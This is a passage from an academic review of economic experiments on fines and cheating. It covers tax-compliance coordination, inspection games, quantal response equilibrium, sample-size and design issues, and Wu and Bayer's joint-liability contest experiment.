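The same difficulty arises with taxes when the chance of an audit depends on how other people report. Alm and McKee (2004) describe this problem in *Tax compliance as a coordination game*. In *Can Transparency Hurt?*, Tan and Yim (2011) ran an experiment in which one treatment had several equilibria and another had only one.

In their game, eight taxpayers each had a high income of 25 euros or a low income of 10. Reporting a low income saved a high earner 10 euros in tax. A computer played the auditor and checked only low reports, up to a maximum of two. If one or two people reported a low income, all of them were audited, but if all eight did, each had only a 25 per cent chance of an audit. A caught liar paid the 10 euros in tax plus a fine of 10. A risk-neutral high earner should therefore lie if the chance of an audit is below 50 per cent, and liars reduce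 that chance for one another.

When half the taxpayers had high incomes on average, there were enough honest low reports to reduce a liar's chance of being audited. A high earner who lied while all the others were honest faced an audit probability of 49 per cent, just low enough to make lying worthwhile. The only equilibrium was for all high earners to lie. When 90 per cent had high incomes, a lone liar faced an audit probability of about 95 per cent. It was then an equilibrium for all high earners to tell the truth, but also for all of them to lie, and there was a mixed equilibrium as well. Tan and Yim stated no hypothesis for this treatment because the theory did not yield a single prediction.

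High earners lied 57 per cent of the time in the first treatment and 34 per cent in the second. In a third treatment, which had a fixed audit probability of 40 per cent and again only one equilibrium, they lied 61 per cent of the time. The lying rate in the treatment with several equilibria differed from each of the others by a statistically significant amount, even though Tan and Yim counted each of the four sessions per treatment as one observation.

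The mixed equilibrium gives a rough idea of why lying was less common. In the treatment with several equilibria, lying pays only if more than about 43 per cent of the other high earners lie. The observed rate was below that, so honesty was usually the better choice. Lying declined steadily to 26 per cent in the last ten of the 30 rounds, which suggests that the group was moving towards the honest equilibrium. But people in the other treatments also lied much less than the predicted 100 per cent, so some of the honesty must have another cause.

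The averages also hide large differences between participants. In the treatment with several equilibria, about 7 per cent lied whenever they had a high income, 33 per cent never lied, and about 60 per cent sometimes did. The cheating rate of 34 per cent therefore does not mean that a third of participants were liars and the rest honest, or that everyone lied a third of the time.

The fine was the same in all treatments, so the experiment does not test whether a larger fine deters lying. It does show that behaviour depends substantially on how many honest people a liar can hide among.

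### Inspectors who respond to the fine

In all the contests so far, a computer checks players with a fixed probability. If human inspectors decide whether to check, a larger fine may change the inspectors' behaviour instead of the offenders'. Game theorists study this with the inspection game.

Suppose a thief gains g and pays a fine F if inspected. The inspector pays k to inspect and receives a reward r for catching a thief, where r is greater than k and F is greater than g. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, nobody steals, but then checking is a waste of money, and if nobody checks, stealing pays. In the only equilibrium, each side leaves the other indifferent:

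- probability of stealing = k / r
- probability of inspection = g / F

The fine appears only in the second formula. A larger fine initially makes stealing less attractive, but as thefts decline, inspections no longer earn back their cost, and inspectors inspect less often until stealing is as common as before. A larger reward for inspectors, by contrast, should reduce theft and leave the frequency of inspections unchanged.

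*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested the first prediction with 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes what appear to be the same sessions in more detail. Participants in Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectors, while the others could steal from one another. In each round, the computer formed new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. Inspecting cost 5 points and catching a thief paid 10, so the predicted theft rate was 50 per cent. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for another 15, and half the sessions began with the larger fine.

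The table gives the range that contains the middle half of the average rates per round.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, small fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, large fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, small fine first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, large fine first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less often when the fine was larger, as the theory predicts, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, though the theory predicts no change. Both effects were highly significant in regressions that account for each person's repeated choices, but not for the influence that people in the same session have on one another.

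In equilibrium, the theft rate has to leave the inspectors indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, so it depends on their costs and rewards. Scruples or caution among the potential thieves therefore cannot easily explain why theft fell. The explanation must lie in how the two sides responded to each other. Rauhut applied a model called fictitious play, in which people respond to how often their opponents have made each choice in the past, and found that both sides learned only slowly.

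In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) tested the second prediction with 200 people. Stronger incentives to inspect reduced theft, as predicted, but also increased inspections. In both experiments, people responded to their own incentives more than they would in equilibrium.

The predicted effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. If inspectors keep it, a larger fine increases their reward for catching a thief, so theft should fall even in theory. With Rauhut's numbers, adding the fine to the inspector's reward would lower the predicted theft rate to 31 per cent for the fine of 6 and to 14 per cent for the fine of 25. In *Encouraging Compliance*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) studied an inspection game in which theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that bonuses for compliance increase them, and fines did reduce violations in their experiment.

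Inspectors may also have motives other than money. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) divided 675 participants into groups of three, in which one person could take a donation meant for the German Red Cross. An enforcer chose the detection probability and paid more for a higher one, but earned nothing for catching anyone. When the enforcer or another participant had chosen the fine, enforcers tended to choose a higher detection probability if the fine was larger. There was no such relationship when a computer had drawn the fine at random.

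Rauhut's inspectors did the opposite, but the two results are compatible. They earned money from each thief they caught, so a fall in theft made checking less profitable. Friehe and colleagues' enforcers more likely wanted to protect the donation or punish the taker, and a large, deliberately chosen fine may have strengthened that wish. Enforcers who set both the fine and the detection probability may also simply have been strict about both. That explanation doesn't apply to the 77 groups where a different person set the fine, but only 11 of them had one of the two larger fines.

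Friehe and colleagues told potential takers the fine but not the probability of detection, and paid them for guessing that probability correctly. On average, their guesses hardly changed with the fine. But 34 per cent expected more detection when the fine was larger, 33 per cent expected less, and only 20 per cent expected no change. Taking still became less common as the fine rose, so the fine appears to have deterred people directly rather than by changing their beliefs about detection.

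### Equilibrium with mistakes

The theories so far assume that people always choose the better option, even if it is better by only a fraction of a point. Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, assumes that people make mistakes, but make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. They also expect their rivals to make mistakes. In its most common form, the probability of cheating is

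x = 1 / (1 + e^(−λG))

where G is the average gain from cheating, given how often the rival cheats. The parameter λ measures how closely people follow their interests. At λ = 0 they toss a coin, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing the better option.

In the worked contest without re-awarding, G is 10 − 0.25F + 7.5x. Because x also depends on G, we have to find the value of x that satisfies both relationships. With λ = 0.2, that value is as follows.

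| Fine | Predicted cheating |
|---|---|
| 30 | 86% |
| 45 | 69% |
| 55 | 50% |
| 65 | 31% |
| 80 | 14% |

Each fine now has one predicted cheating rate, and the rate should be 38 percentage points lower at a fine of 65 than at a fine of 45. The prediction for each fine is unique for any λ below about 0.53. At higher values of λ, people make fewer mistakes and there can again be several equilibria.

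Rauhut and Junker used a related approach to explain the thefts in Leipzig. They simulated people who remember how often they have met each choice and decide partly on the resulting average earnings and partly at random. When the two parts had about equal weight, theft and inspection rates were close to those in the experiment. A model in which people misjudge how often others steal or inspect, but otherwise choose correctly, did not fit. Rauhut and Junker conclude that larger fines reduce crime because people are not fully rational.

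In their account, perfectly rational inspectors would check only 20 per cent of the time when the fine is large, which would make stealing just worthwhile. Real inspectors check more often, partly by mistake, so stealing becomes unprofitable. When the fine is small, they check less than the 83 per cent of the time needed to make stealing unprofitable, so theft is more common than predicted.

The formula above gives a similar result. With λ = 0.2 and Rauhut's payments, it predicts that the larger fine lowers theft from 59 to 28 per cent and inspections from 54 to 39 per cent. Both rates also fell in the experiment, but theft fell by less than predicted. A different λ would fit the theft rates better but the inspection rates worse.

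The freedom to choose λ is also the main weakness of such models. If an experimenter estimates λ from the same data that the model is supposed to explain, a good fit is weak evidence for the model. The gradual decline in the table also looks much like the decline that differing scruples would produce. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at individuals, because someone with strong scruples stays honest in every round, whereas someone who makes mistakes switches back and forth. Some of Tan and Yim's participants never lied, but most switched.

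### Designing a clearer test

The easiest improvement is to report how many players cheated in each group, along with each person's choices over time. This can distinguish pairs that reached different equilibria from pairs in which one player always cheats. But making this distinction takes many groups, because 40 people provide only 20 separate outcomes if both members of each pair always do the same thing. If people change partners within a session, the whole session may settle on one equilibrium, a problem discussed later under matching.

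Experimenters can also ask players how likely they think the rival is to cheat, and pay them for accuracy. In the worked contest, the cheating probability in the mixed equilibrium is the threshold belief above which a player who cares only about money should cheat. This threshold is 17 per cent at a fine of 45 and 83 per cent at a fine of 65. Players who think the rival's chance of cheating is about one half should therefore cheat at 45 but not at 65. If they behave this way, the larger fine deters them, even if the overall cheating rate doesn't change because beliefs differ between the treatments.

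Asking players about their beliefs may prompt them to think about rivals they would otherwise have ignored, and people who intend to cheat may say that everyone does. Paying for both the guess and the choice also lets a cautious player use one to insure against the other. Friehe and colleagues prevented this by paying for either decisions or beliefs, selected at random, though each decision then had less effect on a player's expected earnings.

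The experimenter can also choose fines that each have only one equilibrium, such as 30 and 80. This gives the clearest test of whether a larger fine deters at all, but it leaves out every fine from 40 to 70, the range an organiser might most want to know about. Using Wu's linear prize rule or letting caught cheats keep the prize is another option, but either change removes the feature of real contests that created the problem.

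Re-awarding the prize keeps disqualification and removes the equilibrium in which both players cheat at fines between 40 and 70. It is also realistic, since sports bodies often give a disqualified athlete's medal to the next finisher. But the rule is harder for participants to understand, and there is still a range of lower fines in which exactly one player may cheat. Letting one player choose first, with the other watching, would also remove that equilibrium for fines between 40 and 70, because the first player should stay clean, knowing that the second will copy. This is less realistic, however, since real cheats usually hide their cheating from rivals.

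## Matching, repetition, order and sample size

Wu and Bayer's participants made 4,960 decisions about whether to cheat, but the decisions came from only 62 groups of four. In each group, the same two teams of two competed for all 20 rounds, and in every round the players learned who had wanted to cheat. If one player starts cheating, the other three may follow, so their decisions partly repeat the same information. Each group therefore counts as one independent observation, because players in one group could not affect those in another.

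### What a group is worth

List, Sadoff and Wagner (2010), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, give the standard correction, known as the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of decisions per group and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between groups. If everyone in a group always does the same thing, ρ is 1. Dividing the number of decisions by the design effect gives the number of independent decisions that would be equally informative.

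A group of four people deciding 20 times makes 80 decisions. If the correlation between decisions within the group, ρ, is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.2 = 16.8, so the 80 decisions provide as much information as about 4.8 independent ones. Playing 40 rounds instead of 20 would raise this effective sample size only to 4.9, and no number of rounds could raise it above 5. Adding a second group of four would double the effective sample size.

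An experimenter has to guess ρ or estimate it from a pilot. In *Inference for Group Interaction Experiments*, Fu, Samii and Wang (2026) found values between 0.18 and 0.39 when they reanalysed women's participation in five-person discussions. In a repeated contest, ρ also reflects people's habits. In Kingsuwankul's experiment, one extra point of sabotage in one round was associated with about 0.6 extra points by the same player in the next, other things equal.

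Some researchers ignore the grouping if they assigned each person to a group at random. Fu and colleagues show that this is safe only if group members do not influence one another. When members of simulated random groups of four did influence one another, 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored the groups contained the true effect only 82 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 92 to 95 per cent for intervals that accounted for the groups.

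### How many groups a test needs

Suppose an experimenter wants to detect a fall in cheating from 60 to 50 per cent. The usual standards are a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and a power of 80 per cent, meaning that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. With equally large treatments, List and colleagues' formula gives the number of independent decisions per treatment as

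n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / 0.1² ≈ 387

The 0.55 is the average of the two cheating rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the chosen significance level and power. The table converts the 387 decisions into groups of four that play 20 rounds.

| ρ | Independent decisions per group | Groups per treatment | People per treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
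| 0.05 | 16.2 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 44 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 82 | 328 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 158 | 632 |

Wu and Bayer had between 14 and 17 groups in each of their four main treatments. If ρ were 0.2, an experiment with 16 groups per treatment would detect a ten-point fall only about a quarter of the time. The fall would have to be about 22 points to give 80 per cent power. If an experiment of this size finds no significant difference between two fines, the larger fine may still have a useful effect.

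Many experimenters put 30 people in each treatment. List and colleagues point out that this is enough to detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. But a fall in cheating from 60 to 50 per cent is an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Vasilaky and Brock (2020) provide computer code for power calculations in *Power(ful) Guidelines for Experimental Economists*.

### Fixed partners or new opponents

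Keeping the same people together produces the largest number of independent groups. *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), an experiment on how people compare their purchases with those of others, had 14 sessions of 16 people in permanent groups of four, which made 56 independent groups. Mixing players across the whole session in each round would have produced only 14.

Kingsuwankul's 56 students met a new opponent each round, in four sessions, but the statistical tests treat each student as an independent observation. Two sessions had the doubled fine and two had the doubled inspection probability. There is a one in three probability that both sessions of one kind would have less sabotage than both of the other by chance, so no rank test on four sessions could have been significant. With four sessions per treatment, as in Tan and Yim's tax experiment, this probability is about 3 per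 cent.

The drawback of fixed partners is that they can retaliate. In Wu and Bayer's theory, a contestant should exert very little effort when a rival exerts extremely high effort. In the experiment, contestants tended to exert far more than that, and Wu and Bayer describe some of these episodes as ongoing feuds. Partners can also tacitly agree to stay clean or to take turns cheating.

A compromise is to divide each session into small matching groups and change opponents only within them. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, divided 380 people in Hamburg into 95 groups of four. Each person played two rounds against two different members of the group. This gave everyone a new opponent in each round and produced many independent groups, but only because the experiment was so short. A matching group would need at least 22 people to play 20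 rounds of a two-player contest without anyone meeting the same opponent twice.

### Agreements with a known last round

In theory, partners who know which round is the last cannot sustain an agreement if the one-round game has only one equilibrium and players care only about money. In the prisoner's dilemma with a fine of 60, both players cheat in the last round whatever happened before. Neither can then reward the other for staying clean in the second-to-last round, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Real players often cooperate anyway. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982) explains this by players' uncertainty about each other's options, motives or behaviour.

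If the one-round game has several equilibria, players can sustain an agreement even when they are certain that everyone cares only about money. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that, under weak conditions, a long enough series of rounds can support almost any average earnings that are feasible and no lower than what each player can secure alone. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1996) restates the main condition, which is that each player earns more in one equilibrium of the one-round game than in another. Players can then threaten anyone who breaks the agreement with the equilibrium in which that player earns less.

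The worked contest with re-awarding and a fine of 35 meets this condition. In each of the two equilibria with a single cheat, the cheat earns 51.25 on average and the clean player 40. If both stay clean, each earns 50, but this is not an equilibrium because either player could gain 1.25 by cheating.

Now suppose Ann and Ben play three rounds and see each other's choices. They plan to both stay clean in round 1, then have only Ann cheat in round 2 and only Ben cheat in round 3. If one of them cheats in round 1, the other becomes the only cheat in both remaining rounds. Cheating in round 1 would gain Ann 1.25 but lose her 11.25 later, because she would earn 40 in each remaining round instead of 51.25 and then 40. The threat is credible because their choices in rounds 2 and 3 always form an equilibrium of the one-round game. The same threat could instead make them both cheat in round 1, although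 neither both staying clean nor both cheating is an equilibrium of the one-round game.

In a 20-round contest, Ann and Ben could both avoid cheating for 18 rounds and then take turns cheating in the last two, for a cheating rate of 5 per cent. In the one-round equilibria, the rate is 50 per cent, or 40 per cent if both players randomise. An experimenter who compared these rates might wrongly conclude that the players had strong scruples. Few participants would work out such a plan, but they could easily start taking turns without one. Taking turns is harder if players learn only who was caught, because they cannot punish cheating they do not see.

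### Changing the fine during a session

In a between-subject design, each person faces one fine. In a within-subject design, each person faces several, and the experimenter compares each person's choices across fines. A within-subject design usually needs fewer people because stable differences in scruples cancel out. But people also learn, get bored and remember earlier rounds, which can affect their choices too.

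All of Kingsuwankul's students went through the stages in the same order, so the fall in sabotage once inspections began could be due to the inspections or to ten rounds of practice. Kingsuwankul acknowledges that earlier stages may influence later ones.

Reversing the order of the fines for half the participants can separate the effect of the fine from that of practice. Suppose the larger fine lowers cheating by 15 percentage points and practice lowers it by 10. People who start with the small fine then cheat 25 points less in the second half, while people who start with the large one cheat 5 points more. Half the difference between these changes is 15 points, which is the effect of the fine. The method works only if practice has the same effect in both orders and the first fine does not influence behaviour under the second.

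That second condition may well fail when a game has several equilibria. In the worked contest without re-awarding, where each player does best to copy the other at a fine of 55, pairs who start at a fine of 30 may keep cheating at 55, while pairs who start at 80 stay clean. The same fine could therefore produce a cheating rate of 100 per cent or zero, depending on the earlier fine. *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* (2024) reports a similar problem in a game with five strategies, where players' memories would have led many sessions to the same equilibrium. The experimenters prevented this by swapping two strategies before each session, but such a swap is hardly possible if one strategy is openly called cheating.

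Participants who see the fine change can also guess what the experiment is about, and some may respond because they think they should. In Rauhut's inspection experiment in Leipzig, which used both orders, theft was 12 percentage points lower under the large fine than under the small one in the first 15 rounds, but more than 28 points lower in the last 15, judging by the midpoints of the ranges given earlier. The difference may have grown because people needed time to learn how much the fine mattered, or because the change drew their attention to it. Giving some people the same fine throughout would help to tell these explanations apart.

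### After losing or being caught

People react to what has just happened to them even when the fine stays the same. Necker and Paetzel's participants had five minutes to search up to 20 grids for pairs of numbers that add up to ten, and then reported their own scores. The winner of each round earned 7.50 euros and the loser 2.50. No one was checked or fined during the contest, but the experimenters later compared the reports with the worksheets.

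First-round losers claimed about one grid too many in that round and between two and three too many in the next. Winners' excess claims fell from about three grids to two and a half. Selection explains part of this convergence, because exaggerating helps people win. Necker and Paetzel therefore compared winners and losers with the same first-round performance and exaggeration, so that only the randomly assigned opponent decided who had won. Losing still raised second-round exaggeration by 1.8 grids relative to winning.

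In a contest that disqualifies caught cheats, a player who is caught also loses, so their later behavior mixes a reaction to being caught with a reaction to losing. In Kingsuwankul's experiment, women reduced sabotage by about 1.2 points in the round after being caught, while men hardly changed. In the tournament run by Evans and colleagues, players cheated more after an audit.

These reactions make it harder to compare the effects of different detection probabilities over many rounds. Someone who cheats in all 20 rounds gets caught five times on average if the detection probability is 25 per cent and ten times if it is 50 per cent. A difference in cheating may therefore reflect the threat of being caught or the experience of having been caught in earlier rounds.

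First-round decisions avoid this problem, and they are also independent because participants have not yet reacted to each other. Wu and Bayer's 248 participants provide 248 independent first decisions. But beginners make mistakes. Average effort in the first round was between about 22 and 27, although the theory predicts no more than 15, and Wu and Bayer attribute the excess to confusion. It makes sense to report the first round separately, but not to rely on it alone.

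### Which rounds to pay for

If every round counts towards earnings, the risks of cheating partly average out. With a detection probability of 25 per cent, someone who cheats in all 20 rounds will usually pay between three and seven fines. If only one randomly chosen round counts, the same person pays one fine or none, and a risk-averse person may find that gamble less attractive. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), an experiment in Texas, paid for one of the last ten rounds. Paying for a single round prevents people from changing their behaviour in response to earlier earnings, but it makes large fines hard to collect. A fine of 120 in a contest with a prize of 100 can exceed everything a participant earned in the round that counts, whereas earnings from 20 rounds would probably cover it.

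Paying by rank creates a different problem because it can reward gambles that lower a person's average points, including cheating at the risk of a fine. Suppose five people compete for one gift card and four of them have 200 points. The fifth can also take 200 points, for a one-in-five chance in the tie-break, or gamble on a 40 per cent chance of 250 points and otherwise get 100. The gamble lowers the fifth person's average points from 200 to 160 but doubles their chance of winning the gift card.

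In Kingsuwankul's experiment, the gift cards depended on rank over three rounds, and each win added 100 points. A caught saboteur could not win that round, so a student with one win could lose at most 80 points in fines, even at the doubled rate, and would still rank above everyone with no wins. Students with more wins always ranked above those with fewer, so fines affected the order only among students with the same number of wins. Among them, one fine of 20 usually lowered a student by as many places as one of 40. Doubling the fine could therefore hardly change anyone's reward, which is another reason not to conclude much from its lack of effect on sabotage.

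### What to decide in advance

Experimenters can preregister a study by publishing a dated plan before they collect data. For a contest experiment, the plan should state the independent unit, the number of these units per treatment, and the values of ρ and the effect size used to choose that number. It should also specify the main outcome, the rounds included in the analysis, the statistical test and the reasons for excluding any participants.

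The result can depend on which rounds are analysed. Wu and Bayer analysed the first and last ten rounds separately because early choices were erratic, and some differences between treatments were significant only in the later rounds. Erratic early choices are a sensible reason to split the rounds, but such a result deserves full weight only if the experimenters chose the split before they saw the data.

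The plan also needs a rule for when to stop collecting data. List and colleagues warn that running a few more sessions when a result just misses significance produces more false positives. Testing once halfway and again at the end, both at the 5 per cent level, raises the chance of a false positive to about 8 per cent. An experimenter who wants to test early can use stricter thresholds designed for repeated testing.

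Experimenters can still add treatments after a surprising result if they disclose that the additions were unplanned. Wu and Bayer added two treatments with a fine of 40 after low fines did not have the effect they expected, and they state that these treatments were not part of the original plan.

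## The joint-liability experiment: shared fines for contestants and managers

A contestant does not always decide alone whether to cheat. A coach may press an athlete to dope, and Wu and Bayer give the example of Volkswagen, where senior executives influenced the engineers who designed devices to cheat on emissions tests. If only the contestant pays the fine, the coach or executive can gain from cheating without risking a fine. One remedy is joint liability, which makes both of them pay. Wu and Bayer's theory predicts that this reduces cheating if the fine is large but increases it if the fine is small. Their experiment is an unusually demanding test of a prediction about fine size, because the theory predicts that raising the fine from just 55 to 65 ECU will reverse the effect of joint liability.

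The closest earlier theory they cite is Crocker and Slemrod's model of corporate tax evasion, in which penalties on a firm's chief financial officer reduce evasion more than penalties on its shareholders. That model has no rival firm, whereas in a contest a team member's reasons for cheating can also depend on what the other team does.

### Why a shared fine can backfire

Two teams compete for a shared prize V. Each has a contestant, who exerts effort, and a manager, who does not. The contestant receives a fraction r of the team's share of the prize and the manager receives the rest. A round has three steps:

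1. All four players state whether they want their team to cheat. For each team, the computer picks one member at random and carries out that person's wish.
2. Everyone learns what both teams have done, and the contestants choose their efforts. Cheating multiplies the force of a contestant's effort by δ.
3. The computer catches each cheating team with probability p. A caught team pays a fine f, of which the contestant pays a fraction η and the manager the rest.

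Under individual liability η is 1, so the manager pays nothing. Wu and Bayer use the random pick in place of bargaining within the team to keep the game simple. They defend the assumption that rivals can see cheating on the grounds that doping often noticeably changes an athlete's body or results. The assumption also makes the model solvable.

In equilibrium both contestants exert the same effort, so a team's share depends only on who cheats. A lone cheating team raises its share from a half to δ/(1 + δ). If the rival team cheats, cheating raises the share from 1/(1 + δ) to a half. The increase is the same in both cases:

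k = (δ − 1) / (2(1 + δ))

The manager receives a fraction 1 − r of this increase and pays a fraction 1 − η of the expected fine. A manager who cares only about money therefore wants to cheat if

(1 − r)kV > (1 − η)pf

The contestant's calculation also includes effort. A contestant whose team wins a share s of the prize spends rVs(1 − s) on effort in equilibrium, which leaves rVs². With δ = 2, cheating therefore gains 7/36 of rV against a clean team and 5/36 against a cheating one, as in the earlier example without managers, where the gains were 17.5 and 12.5 out of 90. The average of the two is 1/6, which is also the value of k. For any δ, a contestant whose rival team cheats half the time wants to cheat if

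rkV > ηpf

Under individual liability, a large enough fine deters the contestant, but the manager still wants to cheat because the fine doesn't apply to managers. Teams whose members disagree in this way cheat half the time, so the overall cheating rate is 50 per cent.

Adding the two conditions shows when joint liability can change this. Both members can want to cheat only if the expected fine, pf, is below kV, and both can want to stay clean only if it is above kV, where V is the prize and k = (δ − 1)/(2(1 + δ)). Above this threshold, the organiser can split the fine so that it deters both members. Below it, no split deters both, and some deter neither because they reduce the contestant's share too much without making the manager's large enough.

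### Fines of 55 and 65

Wu and Bayer set the prize at 90 ECU, δ at 2 and the detection probability at 25 per cent. The contestant received two-thirds of the team's share and, under joint liability, paid two-thirds of the fine. The critical expected fine is one-sixth of the prize, or 15 ECU, so with a 25 per cent chance of detection the critical fine is 60 ECU. The four main treatments combined individual or joint liability with a fine of 55 or 65 ECU. Participants in the 62 fixed groups kept the same role for all 20 rounds.

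With these numbers, cheating gains the manager 5 ECU. It gains the contestant 10 ECU if the rival team cheats half the time. A fine of 65 ECU costs a cheating team 16.25 ECU on average. The manager pays 5.42 ECU of this and the contestant 10.83, so each share is just large enough to deter cheating. With a fine of 55 ECU, the average cost falls to 13.75 ECU, and the shares of 4.58 for the manager and 9.17 for the contestant are just too small.

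At the small fine, both managers and one contestant cheat, and the other contestant does not. When those three want to cheat, the cheating contestant's team always cheats, and the other contestant would then gain only 8.33 ECU by cheating, less than the 9.17 ECU it would cost. At the large fine, a contestant gains 11.67 ECU by cheating if no one else cheats, so one contestant cheats and the other three players do not.

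The table compares these predictions with the average choices over all 20 rounds.

| Liability | Fine | Managers, predicted | Managers, observed | Contestants, predicted | Contestants, observed | Overall, predicted | Overall, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 55 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 45% | 50% | 62% |
| Individual | 65 | 100% | 80% | 0% | 42% | 50% | 61% |
| Joint | 55 | 100% | 62% | 50% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
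| Joint | 65 | 0% | 56% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 53% |

Under individual liability, the size of the fine made almost no difference to the overall rate of cheating, as predicted. There was less cheating under joint liability than under individual liability when the fine was large, and no more when it was small. Wu and Bayer conclude that organisers can introduce joint liability without working out whether the fine is above the critical level, because at worst it leaves cheating unchanged.

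In their defence, they point to the results for each role. Joint liability made managers cheat less and contestants cheat more, both in the direction the theory predicts. At the small fine, the two changes cancelled out. The theory does not predict this, because managers who pay a third of a fine of 55 should cheat as much as before.

### The follow-up with a fine of 40

Wu and Bayer used the unplanned treatments with a fine of 40 to test whether a fine of 55 had been too large to tempt contestants once managers shared it. Judging by the numbers of observations, 34 more groups took part. At this lower fine, Wu and Bayer predicted that two of the four players would cheat under individual liability and all four under joint liability, giving overall rates of 50 and 100 per cent. They observed 58 per cent under individual liability and 63 per cent under joint liability.

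This is better evidence against backfiring than the first comparison, because a jointly liable manager gains 1.67 ECU from cheating after the expected fine, four times as much as at a fine of 55. But under individual liability, the theory also allows predictions other than 50 per cent. A contestant who pays the whole fine of 40 loses an average of 10 ECU in fines when the team cheats, which is exactly what the contestant gains by cheating if the rival team cheats half the time.

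If one contestant stays clean, the other is therefore indifferent and may cheat with any probability from zero to one. The first contestant still prefers to stay clean, so each of these combinations is an equilibrium. The overall cheating rate can be anything from 50 to 75 per cent, which includes the observed 58 per cent. The predicted rise under joint liability is then 25 to 50 percentage points, not exactly 50. Wu and Bayer's theorem covers only fines above 40 for this contest. A fine of 45 would have avoided the problem. Contestants under individual liability would then lose 1.25 ECU by cheating, while all four players should still cheat under joint liability.

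### Two cents a round

Managers are predicted to vote for cheating 100 per cent of the time at a fine of 55 and never at a fine of 65, but the difference in their earnings is small. If the team cheats, a jointly liable manager gains 0.42 ECU at the fine of 55 and loses 0.42 ECU at 65. Since the computer follows the manager's vote only half the time, voting to cheat changes average earnings by 0.21 ECU, or about two Australian cents. Over 20 rounds this comes to 42 cents, in a session that paid 26 dollars on average. Wu and Bayer do not report these amounts, which follow from their payoff formulas.

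Almost any other motive outweighs two cents. At either fine, a manager who would give up five cents to avoid being on a cheating team should vote against cheating, and one who would give up five cents for a better chance of beating the other team should vote for it.

Experimental economists have long disagreed about how to judge a theory when mistakes cost little. Harrison (1989), in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions*, re-examined experiments in which bids seemed to refute a simple equilibrium theory. Harrison argued that researchers should look at how much people lost on average by departing from the theory, instead of how far their bids were from the predicted ones. By that standard, the evidence was too weak to reject the theory. In a comment on the article, Cox, Smith and Walker, whose research Harrison had criticised, defended the use of bids to test theories of bidding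 and noted that Harrison had reconsidered only a small part of the evidence.

Small losses are common in such experiments. In *Measuring Players' Losses in Experimental Games* (1997), Fudenberg and Levine examined several games in which players could have earned more. They found average losses of 3 to 64 cents per player, for stakes of 2 to 30 dollars.

The next table shows the results of applying Harrison's standard to the joint-liability experiment. It lists how much a vote to cheat changed a player's average earnings, in Australian cents, assuming contestants chose their equilibrium efforts. For contestants, the calculation uses the actual cheating rate of teams in the same treatment.

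| Liability | Fine | Managers: cents per vote to cheat | Managers who cheated | Contestants: cents per vote to cheat | Contestants who cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 40 | +25 | 86% | −1 | 34% |
| Individual | 55 | +25 | 80% | −21 | 45% |
| Individual | 65 | +25 | 80% | −33 | 42% |
| Joint | 40 | +8 | 74% | +14 | 51% |
| Joint | 55 | +2 | 62% | +2 | 62% |
| Joint | 65 | −2 | 56% | −5 | 50% |

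The percentages for the fine of 40 appear to cover only the last ten rounds. They imply a gap of 2.8 percentage points between joint and individual liability, which matches the gap in those rounds but not the five-point gap over all 20 rounds.

Managers cheated more often the more they stood to gain, as the quantal response model in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) predicts. If we set λ in the earlier formula so that managers who gain 25 cents from a vote to cheat do so 80 per cent of the time, the formula predicts that 53 per cent cheat when they gain two cents and 47 per cent when they lose two cents. The observed difference is also 6 percentage points, but both observed rates are about 9 points higher than predicted.

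Wu and Bayer conclude that managers cheat less under joint liability, however severe the fine is. But so little money was at stake that a large response to the fine would have been surprising. Their data do not show how managers would react to a fine that clearly made cheating unprofitable.

Under individual liability, more than 40 per cent of contestants' votes at fines of 55 and 65 were for cheating, even though voting to cheat cost them 21 and 33 cents respectively and staying clean was the better choice whatever the rival team did. Weak incentives therefore cannot explain these votes. One possible reason is the profit calculator that contestants could use when choosing their effort. It left out possible fines, according to the instructions in Wu's thesis, which contains an earlier analysis of the same participants. This would have made cheating look more profitable on the screen than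 it was. Contestants may also have valued beating the other team.

Under individual liability, about 20 per cent of managers' votes were against cheating, although each of those votes cost the manager 25 cents. Wu suggests that some managers cared about their contestant, who would have had to pay the whole fine.

### Extra effort and the critical fine

The critical fine of 60 holds only if both contestants choose the same effort. Contestants worked harder than predicted, especially when their own team cheated. Wu's estimates imply that when only one team cheated, its contestant exerted about one unit more effort than the contestant on the other team. Wu suggests that contestants who cheated felt they had to make the cheating worthwhile.

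Even a one-unit difference in effort raises the critical fine for managers. If the cheating contestant exerts 18 and the clean one 17, both close to the average effort, the cheating team gets 67.9 per cent of the prize instead of 66.7. The manager then gains 5.38 ECU from cheating instead of 5, and the critical fine rises from 60 to between 64 and 65. The difference in effort is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the large fine may have been barely above the critical level, or not above it at all.

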